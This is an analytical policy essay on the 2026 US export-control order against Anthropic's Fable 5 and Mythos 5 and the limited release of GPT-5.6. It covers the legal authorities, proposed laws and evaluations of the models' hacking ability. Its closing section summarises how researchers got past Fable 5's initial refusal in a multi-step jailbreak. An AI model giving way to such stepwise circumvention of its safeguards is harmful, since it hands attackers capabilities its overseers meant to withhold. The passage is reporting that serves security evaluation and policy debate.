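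Within days, officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Axios' source gave its "Mythos-like" capability as the reason. OpenAI had presented the series as its strongest yet, with increased capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, according to DW, and rated the most powerful version below its highest level of cyber risk. It had not called GPT-5.6 too dangerous for the public. The company had been showing the models to officials for a month, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect severe restrictions. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* reports that Lutnick then advised Altman against even a staggered launch until other agencies had signed off.

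So officials did not need a warning like Anthropic's before they restricted a model. Critics can reply that the term "Mythos-like" refers to a model whose fearsome reputation Anthropic created. On 13 June an administration official had told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If Anthropic's warning helped to set that bar, its candour also contributed to the restriction that delayed OpenAI by two weeks. But officials may have based the bar on what they had seen Mythos do. Fortune also attributed Washington's concern partly to OpenAI's own cyber model, so officials were not relying on Anthropic's word alone.

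A warning was not enough to cause an intervention either. In 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too risky to publish in full, and no government intervened. In 2026 officials went two months without intervening after the Mythos warning, approved a list of 111 organisations to use the model, and let Fable 5 launch.

| Model | The maker's public account | Relations with officials | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
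| GPT-2 (2019) | Too risky to publish in full | No known dispute | None |
| Mythos Preview (April–May 2026) | Too dangerous for general release | Improving after the Pentagon dispute | Opposed wider access, then approved a list of users |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Fable 5 safe enough with safeguards; Mythos 5 for trusted users only | Strained | Export control order |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (June 2026) | A tool for security work | Cooperative | No public objection |
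| GPT-5.6 (June–July 2026) | Strongest yet, but below the top cyber risk level | Cooperative | Request for a limited preview |

The cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. GPT-2 had no significant hacking ability, so its case shows only that a warning about a weak model may draw no government response. The most informative case would be a company on good terms with the White House that released a model as capable as Mythos to the public without mentioning danger. Officials restricted GPT-5.6, which comes closest to that case.

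### The Pentagon dispute and the wish for control

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave some officials a reason to dislike the company that was unrelated to its warnings about hacking. Herrera and Nolan write that the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they couldn't agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given a US business before. Gizmodo wrote that there were plenty of reasons to suspect the June order had little or nothing to do with safety.

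Sacks denied any connection, and a White House official told Axios the Pentagon fight was completely unrelated. Their colleagues made this harder to believe. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever" and that every passing day proved it right. Mowshowitz also quotes an Axios report that the administration regarded the security expert who had spoken up for Anthropic as a "radical Democrat", though her politics have no bearing on what a jailbreak can do.

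A grudge alone is a poor explanation for the rest of the record. Relations had seemed to improve in April, and in May some officials were trying to get Mythos to more government agencies while others defended the ban in court. The Commerce Department lifted the June controls after 18 days. Officials also restricted OpenAI, whose chief executive had sat beside the president at the G7 summit.

The dispute may explain how harshly officials acted better than why they acted. OpenAI received a request and kept about 20 customers, whereas Anthropic received an order that threatened criminal penalties and lost every user of both models. Another possible explanation for this difference is that GPT-5.6 was not yet public and OpenAI agreed to wait, while Fable 5 was already public and Anthropic had not agreed to withdraw it.

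Some also suspect that officials simply wanted power over the industry. One person familiar with the order told Axios that its "ultimate effect" would be that companies "will not screw with the White House". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute saw a pattern in the NSA's growing role, talk of the government taking equity stakes in AI companies, and the export control. Dean Ball argued that the administration used its claim that it wasn't regulating AI as an excuse to refuse laws that would have limited its power.

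These observations show that the outcome suited officials who wanted control, but not that they planned it. Officials who mainly wanted control would probably not have returned Fable 5 within three weeks or exempted open models from review in August. But the government did get Anthropic's promise of expanded early access to its future models, a form of control that outlasted the order.

### What the participants can and cannot tell us

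The government's sources mostly blamed Anthropic's conduct on 12 June, and one complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness". If they are right, the April warning and Amazon's report were not enough to cause the intervention, and Amodei's answer on the phone was decisive. But an official who had acted out of dislike for Anthropic would also have good reason to give this account. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding, which let it disagree with officials without accusing them of bad faith.

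Sacks's post is good evidence that an influential adviser considered the warnings a useful justification. It is weaker evidence that the warnings influenced the decision-makers, because he relied on conversations with others and wrote the post the day after the order, and people often find their best arguments for a decision after making it. Lutnick wrote his letter before the public argument started, so it would have been better evidence if he had given specific reasons.

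Testimony is more trustworthy when both sides agree or when speakers admit something that weakens their own case. Both sides agree that a reported jailbreak led to Friday's calls. Mowshowitz considered the order deeply stupid, but he conceded that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 offline when officials asked, then argued with them afterwards. He also thought an explicit threat of export controls that day might have persuaded Amodei to take it offline.

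No participant can testify to what would have happened if Anthropic had never issued its warning. The officials also had different concerns. Bessent was worried about banks, the NSA was worried about who was getting access to Mythos, and Hegseth had his own dispute with the company. The warning may have mattered much more to some of them than to others. Internal messages and the NSA's assessment of Amazon's findings would be better evidence than further interviews.

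Present evidence suggests that Anthropic's warning contributed to the order by drawing officials' attention to the Mythos class and giving them a ready justification for acting. But the model's abilities, Amazon's report and Anthropic's reluctance to withdraw probably mattered more. Any influence the warning had in the case of GPT-5.6 was indirect.

### The critics disagree

Some people who had long accused Anthropic of inviting regulation did not welcome it when it came. Thierer acknowledged the temptation to say "Play stupid games, win stupid prizes", since the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", but he called the order "truly outrageous". In a joint post, he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said the debate over Anthropic was "no surprise", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*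 (2026). But they compared the takedown to the Food and Drug Administration suddenly ordering everyone to stop drinking milk, without explanation. They feared that companies would "slow-walk new models" if officials could act this way at any time.

Thierer and Chilson therefore accept much of the causal claim but still blame officials for the order. Evans took a similar position. He mocked the activists and also complained of "random unqualified officials banning and unbanning products". Mowshowitz reports that the investor Martin Casado first reasoned that because Mythos was a cyberweapon, any jailbreak was unacceptable, but later spoke out against the order.

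Others seemed more willing to judge the order by which company it targeted. Ball accused the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen of approving of export controls on AI models when they hurt a company he disliked, after treating a much milder Biden-era reporting requirement as an existential threat to American AI. This is Ball's hostile description of Andreessen's view.

Sacks had defended the most restrictive action the US government had ever taken against an AI model, but just over two weeks later he sounded different. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported on 29 June that, after the request to OpenAI, he had warned against abandoning the pro-innovation strategy Trump had announced a year earlier, writing, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

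His two positions are compatible if the June order was an exception. Sacks had described it as a reluctant response to one company's refusal to repair a particular fault. OpenAI had cooperated, and officials restricted its model because of its general abilities, with no public report of a jailbreak. But the June order had made further restrictions easier to imagine. Sacks also argued that a company's own warnings justify holding it to a stricter standard, but that argument gave no reason for OpenAI to wait.

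### Warnings as marketing or regulatory capture

If Anthropic exaggerated the danger, the critics' case is much stronger, because the company would have misled officials into taking away a useful product for little benefit. If the warning was accurate, officials had reason to worry regardless of what Anthropic said. The sincerity of the warnings therefore affects who deserves blame, as well as the companies' reputations.

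Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and Vance had suggested in Paris that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Scott Alexander (2026) describes two other versions of the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. One is that companies use warnings of danger as advertising, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. The other is that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. Alexander calls all these stories clearly false.

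Much of his evidence concerns people with no company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried.

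Alexander also shows that Amodei held his views before he started his business. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations developing advanced AI could be made to cooperate on safety. He pursues the same idea in his 2026 essays.

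This is persuasive evidence that Amodei believes what he says. But Thompson, in his Stratechery essay, thinks Anthropic's safety arguments work precisely because the company believes them, and that they keep leading to policies that are also good for its business. For example, Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, even for corporate customers it had promised not to keep any data from. It cited safety and said it would not train on the data, though Thompson suspects it eventually will.

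Thompson's best example is a restriction on AI research. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 secretly less useful to people developing large language models, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid accelerating less careful developers, but the policy would also have handicapped its competitors. After objections, it dropped the secrecy and openly sent such requests to Opus 4.8. Critics have better grounds for suspicion here than with the Mythos warning, because Anthropic itself decided who would be restricted.

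If the Mythos warning was an attempt at regulatory capture, it failed badly. Officials restricted Anthropic first and most severely, and any advantage went to its competitors until they came under review too. That failure doesn't rule out the motive, but capture requires rules that the established firm can meet more easily than its competitors, and in June there were no published rules.

The bill that Anthropic drafted in the autumn is a better place to look for capture. It would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Neely, a governance adviser, credited the company with proposing a test that courts could enforce, but warned that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. Mowshowitz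 (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's explanation that it had turned its published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices, but does not find it satisfactory. Mowshowitz had defended Anthropic in June, so his attack on its bill in October is some evidence against the view that safety advocates simply promote the company's interests.

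### Who promotes each side, and what surveys show

Critics often say that wealthy donors are behind the warnings. Johnston looked for organised support behind the critics. He used keyword searches, with help from AI tools, to collect more than 10,000 tweets from September 2026 and the weeks around it. He then identified dozens of accounts that criticised AI safety advocates and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Two of these were that effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, is a "doomer cult", and that existing liability law can replace regulation.

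All nine became more frequent immediately after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew 173 million views. Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and its political organisations. They included the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy.

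Because Johnston selected accounts promoting the criticism, he cannot tell what share of all critics have ties to the industry. A sudden increase in criticism after a famous resignation could also come from many people reacting independently to the same news. Johnston found active critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismiss safety fears as company hype. He also acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk. Money evidently helps both sides reach an audience, so neither can discredit the other's arguments merely by pointing to its donors.

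Surveys can show whether people are concerned about AI even when no company or donor pays them to say so. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a comparably "permanent and severe" way. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority.

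The result makes it hard to argue that AI companies invented the fear, but it is less useful for judging the June interventions. The researchers were answering a question about a permanent catastrophe, not about hackers using a particular model, and they answered it well before Mythos existed. A person could put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still think the order against Fable 5 was a mistake, as several of Anthropic's defenders did. A person could also want more safety research without wanting officials to delay releases.

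Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, which suggests that the general public's attention to AI grew more in one week after Coxon's resignation than it had over the previous year. Attention would have grown whether people believed Coxon's warning or thought it absurd.

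## The law that was used and the laws proposed

Export controls developed around items that one party transfers to another, such as machine parts, chips and blueprints. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied them to an AI service that customers use by typing questions. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of the law. If Lutnick lacked the power to do it, it is harder to blame the weeks without Fable 5 on people who had warned about such models, because a lawful response to the same warnings would have been different.

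### How a letter creates a licence requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, administers the Export Administration Regulations. Most products they cover can be exported without a licence. BIS publishes a list of those that need one and normally changes it by issuing a public rule.

An "is informed" letter is a faster tool. Lutnick relied on a version of it in section 744.22 of the regulations, which BIS publishes under the heading *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It works as follows:

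1. The section already bars a company from exporting any item under the regulations without a licence if it knows that the item is meant for military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few other countries, including Iran and North Korea.
2. BIS can decide that particular exports carry an "unacceptable risk" of reaching such users, and notify the company individually.
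3. From then on the company needs a licence for those exports, even if the item is not on the control list and the company knows of no military buyer.
4. The company may apply for a licence, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

The letter is therefore close to a ban that lasts until BIS lifts it. BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comments before issuing it.

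Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern dealings with specific buyers, and a public rule often follows. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, quoted in News Times, covered "any destination worldwide", a scope that Just Security called unprecedented.

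The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled design file in San Francisco, the file has legally been exported to India. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so an Anthropic employee with a green card could keep using the models, but a colleague on a visa could not.

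### The two provisions

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so lawyers could check the legal authorities Lutnick had named. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two, section 744.22 and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but neither fits the order well.

Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world, including a nurse in Canada. Officials could answer that anyone with an account can pass on what the model produces, so the risk does not depend on where the customer lives. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which partly restored Mythos 5, is consistent with this reasoning, since it referred to what Axios quotes as "diversion risks". But the section lets BIS require licences for "specific exports", and a rule that broad is hard to describe as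 specific.

The statute is more favorable to the government. *Title 50—War and National Defense* of the U.S. Code allows the Commerce Secretary to impose interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required for export", which is an explicit basis for acting by letter. However, the power covers only technology that several agencies have together identified as essential to national security, through a process that must include public notice and comment. The letter came three days after Fable 5's launch, too soon for a comment period on that model, so officials would have to point to an earlier identification broad enough to include it.

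Congress also required the agencies to consider how controls might affect the development of the technology in the United States. The law therefore addressed the critics' worry about progress eight years before the order. When choosing how strict a control to impose, the Secretary must consider the end users and the countries that already face restrictions. A worldwide licence requirement for all foreigners treats every foreign end user and country the same.

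### Does answering a prompt export anything?

When a programmer in Paris asks Fable 5 to check code for flaws, the request goes to a data centre that runs the model, and text comes back. No one in Paris receives a copy of the model. Whether Anthropic has exported something therefore depends on what the law counts as the export.

Model weights are the easiest case for the government. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard essay also concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that they included some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

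Individual answers could also count as exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack for a foreign user, that answer could therefore be an export. Rozenshtein finds this argument plausible. It would not cover a recipe or a translation, though, so it justifies blocking certain answers but not the whole model, unless the company's filters cannot separate them. The legal argument then depends on how badly the filters had failed, which Amodei and the officials disputed by telephone.

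The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick did not use this theory. He named the two models but did not name any category of answer or specify which controlled items their answers might help someone build. BIS has also taken the position that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, and access to an answer a model has not yet written is only potential.

The main obstacle to the broadest theory, that using the model remotely is itself an export, is BIS's own record. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing cloud computing is not subject to the regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS's advisory opinions treated software hosted on an American server the same way, provided that foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence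 key or controlled technology. These conditions match an ordinary customer's use of Fable 5 almost exactly.

The government's best reply is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what makes a model valuable, the line between using it and obtaining it is less clear than it was for older software. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that risk does not turn access to object code into a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should turn access to a model into one.

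The analogy is good but imperfect, because reverse engineering starts from a complete copy of the program, while distillation produces an imitation that may lack some of the original's abilities. That difference favours Anthropic. But one distilled model can serve millions of people, which may be why officials worried about distillation.

Anthropic could also have invoked the exception for published software. To protect the free exchange of information, the regulations do not cover software that a company has made widely available to the public. An open-weight model fits this description better than Fable 5, whose code and weights stayed private. But the government would have trouble relying on that difference. There was a deemed export to control only if answering a prompt releases the model, and in that case Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the general public before the letter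 arrived. The government would not have this difficulty with Mythos 5, because only selected organisations had it.

Sanctions law would not easily have avoided these problems. The Harvard essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them prohibits controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The essay describes the export regulations as lacking such a limit, but the provision Lutnick cited also forbids him to control technology protected by the same part of the sanctions statute. Anthropic could therefore have raised the informational-materials objection to the half of the order based on that provision, though less easily to the half based on section 744.22.

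Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June before the letter was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The later Harvard essay called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain", and its view is better informed because it was written with access to the letter's text. The order was probably legally sound as applied to foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, but doubtful as applied to customers, who made up nearly all the people it cut off.

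### The Legion lawsuit

An Anthropic customer, rather than Anthropic itself, challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. It told the court that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

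According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the export control statute. It also argued that Fable 5 counted as protected informational material. Arguing about the limits of the statute, rather than simply calling the order unreasonable, makes sense because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge arbitrary action by a federal agency.

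Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling on the order's legality has become public. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so the government could ask a judge to dismiss the case as moot. Legion could reply that an agency should not escape review by lifting controls just after someone sues, especially if it may impose them again. Lutnick had reserved the right on 26 June to adjust the licence requirements, which supports Legion's argument, though he did so before lifting the controls.

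The order lasted 18 days, and few lawsuits reach a decision that quickly. Officials could use the power repeatedly without a court ever deciding whether they have it.

### Congress and remote access

Months before the order, on 12 January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give BIS a clearer power over remote use. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS require licences and impose penalties for remote access to controlled items, as it does for physical exports.

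The House text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item from another location over a network, including the internet or a cloud service. Using a model that runs on a server could count as remote access if BIS controlled the model itself. Officials would still have to determine that this use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

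Rozenshtein treats the bill as a sign that current law does not cover foreign customers of American online software. The bill supports that reading but does not prove it, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have, and the 2026 House cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018.

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. The Senate version is narrower, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends widening its definition of cloud infrastructure. A law about rented infrastructure might not apply to a finished model that customers use through a website. The Senate still had not approved the bill in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged lawmakers to support it.

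In November BIS restricted remote computing without waiting for the bill. BIS (2026) announced an interim rule on "chips and servers" that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to issue. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS thus controls the sale of the chip based on how it will be used, and does not have to call the remote use an export.

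The same rule formally removed the category for model weights from the published control list. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025, and Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the rule containing it. BIS had used an unpublished letter to restrict two models five months before the November rule, which does not settle whether BIS could send another such letter.

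### Was the process at fault?

Many critics of the June order accept that governments may need to restrict a dangerous model but object to how officials did it. Representative Sam Liccardo, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, called the order a "significant new application" of export powers that raised questions for the whole industry. Just Security's analysis suggested that Commerce could publish the nature of the threat, the repairs it wanted and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. The analysis added that without wider regulation, officials might have no tool except private orders to individual companies.

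*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that such orders turn into policy as they accumulate, because companies eventually treat the precedents as a rule that nobody debated. CAISI already tests models, but no published standard ties its findings to consequences. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after the 2 June order, which made this problem harder to fix.

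Better procedure would have prevented some of the harm. If BIS had told Anthropic which requests worried it, the company could have blocked those and kept answering everything else. An order limited to the countries named in section 744.22 would not have affected Americans and allies, though Anthropic would still have needed a way to identify users who hid their location. If BIS had published its criteria, other developers would also have known whether their own models were at risk.

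But some of the delay came from caution. Officials wanted the jailbreak closed before Fable 5 returned, and engineers needed time to build and test a new classifier. A polite, well-reasoned order with the same demand would have kept the model offline for much of the same period. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI faced no export order and cooperated throughout the preview, yet the public still got the model 13 days after the first partners did.

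A fair process could even lead to more restrictions, depending on the standard. Hoefer distinguishes between judging a model by whether it adds to what an adversary can already do and judging it only by whether it has a sensitive capability. Anthropic argued that other public models could do what Amazon's researchers had shown. That argument might have cleared Fable 5 under a test of added risk, but it would have been a reason to restrict the other models too under a test of capability.

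Hoefer sees a serious case for each standard. Controlling something that is available everywhere hurts American companies a lot and denies an adversary little, but nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. Officials may also drift towards the capability test because judging added risk would require current knowledge of every comparable model in the world. People who mainly fear slower progress therefore have as much reason to care about the standard as about the procedure.

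### What could replace the letter

Days before the order, Amodei had proposed a different power. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment". He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The bill Anthropic drafted in the autumn made the proposal more specific by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a judge.

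Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took another approach in their draft Great American AI Act, released in June, which would require independent audits of frontier developers. An auditor can establish whether a company follows its own safety rules, which would give officials better evidence than a telephone call from a rival company. But an audit does not determine who may stop a release or how a company can contest that decision. The draft would also override state and local laws on AI development while preserving those on deployment, according to the Center for AI Safety. It could displace much of what three states have already enacted, since their laws regulate the companies that build the models.

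California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reported that the state had opened registration for developers and that the law applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

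The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more direct power. The Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. It can also ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these rules.

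| Measure | Who decides on a release | Evidence | Speed | How a company can contest it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Commerce Department | "Unacceptable risk"; reasons may stay secret | Hours | Licence application, presumed denied; limited court claims | Existing power, untested for model access |
| Amodei's June proposal | Government | Third-party assessment | As long as the assessment takes | Protections against arbitrary decisions | Proposal |
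| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Court timetable | Court hearing | Draft |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Published framework, incident reports | Reports within 15 days | In court, if the state seeks a penalty | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Published framework, incident reports | Reports within 72 hours | In court, if the state seeks a penalty | In force from 1 January 2027 |
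| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Independent audit | Yearly, from 2028 | In court, if the state seeks a penalty | In force from the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, for the EU market | Company documents, the Commission's own evaluation | Usually at least 10 working days for a reply | Hearing, then the EU courts | Enforceable since 2 August |

The state laws would not have taken Fable 5 offline. They are meant to inform officials and the public, and they let the developer decide whether to release a model. In California, Anthropic might not even have had to report Amazon's finding, because a jailbreak that researchers discover in a test and that harms nobody probably does not count as a critical incident. People who oppose a government veto may like these limits, but an official who believed on 12 June that attackers could soon use the model would have had no power to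 act under them.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce would probably have failed to persuade a judge if Katie Moussouris's account of Amazon's report was right. The NSA's assessment might have changed the outcome, and a judge can read classified evidence that the public cannot. Under Amodei's earlier version, the outcome would have depended on who the assessors were. They would have needed to be independent of both Anthropic and Amazon, because Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had a role in reporting the jailbreak.

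The European procedure gives a company ten working days, or two weeks, to answer. Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days, so if American officials had followed a similar timetable, the model would have stayed on sale for most of that time. This would have been better for customers if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but dangerous if the officials were right. The EU rules allow a shorter period in urgent cases, so a lot would depend on who decides what is urgent.

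A US federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the other party and hear that party soon afterwards. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Such an order against Fable 5 would have lapsed on 26 June, the day Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, unless officials had persuaded a judge that the danger remained.

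## What tests and incidents show about the danger

The danger depended on how much better the model beneath Fable 5's safeguards was at attacking computers than models already on sale, and on how much of that ability Amazon's jailbreak made available. Anthropic and the officials argued mostly about the jailbreak, but outsiders have tested the underlying model much more thoroughly than the jailbreak.

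### How good Mythos was at hacking

To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, meaning code or input that uses the flaw to crash a program or take control of it. The day before the June order, Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about these two skills.

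To compare models on exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted each model's score over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were level. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and partly to older benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

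The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in April. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, at a time when all the leading models were improving fast. The US government's CAISI included results from ExploitBench in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an exploit it can build from each. Mythos Preview earned 57 percent of the available points and GPT-5.5 earned 41 percent. CAISI had switched off the filters around both models, so these scores approximate what someone who got past the filters could do.

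The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This saves experts a lot of checking, but it is a smaller advance than the "leap" Anthropic described in its announcement.

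Mythos looked weaker still in a later test, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). The test used 144 real flaws of a single kind, in which an application shows one user's data to another without checking permission. Mythos found 20, and Anthropic's Opus 5 found a share almost three times as large. The comparison has serious weaknesses. Semgrep could use Mythos only inside an Anthropic security product set up to look for many kinds of flaw, and it graded Mythos's answers by a different method. Semgrep also sells a product for finding such flaws. Still, the result fits Epoch AI's view that Mythos was not far ahead at finding flaws in general.

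Officials had good reason to worry about exploits. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 completed 37 percent of the long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test devised by the testing company Irregular, while Opus 4.8 completed 17 percent. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed completely, the public would have had a model considerably better at cyberattacks than any Anthropic had sold before.

### What the jailbreak let out

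Amazon's researchers mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws, the task where its advantage over other models was least clear. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* relays an account of the research from Katie Moussouris, the expert who read it at Anthropic's invitation. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code they knew was vulnerable and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers worked through several steps by hand and got it to write scripts that could test whether a patch worked. Because the flaws were already known, the exercise could not show whether Fable 5 would find new ones for an attacker.

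Anthropic later gave weaker models the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit, including GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, the three most recent Opus models and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line. If this is right, the finding gave attackers nothing new, and the chance of a serious incident from this jailbreak would have been almost the same with the restriction (p₁ in the fourth link) as without it (p₀).

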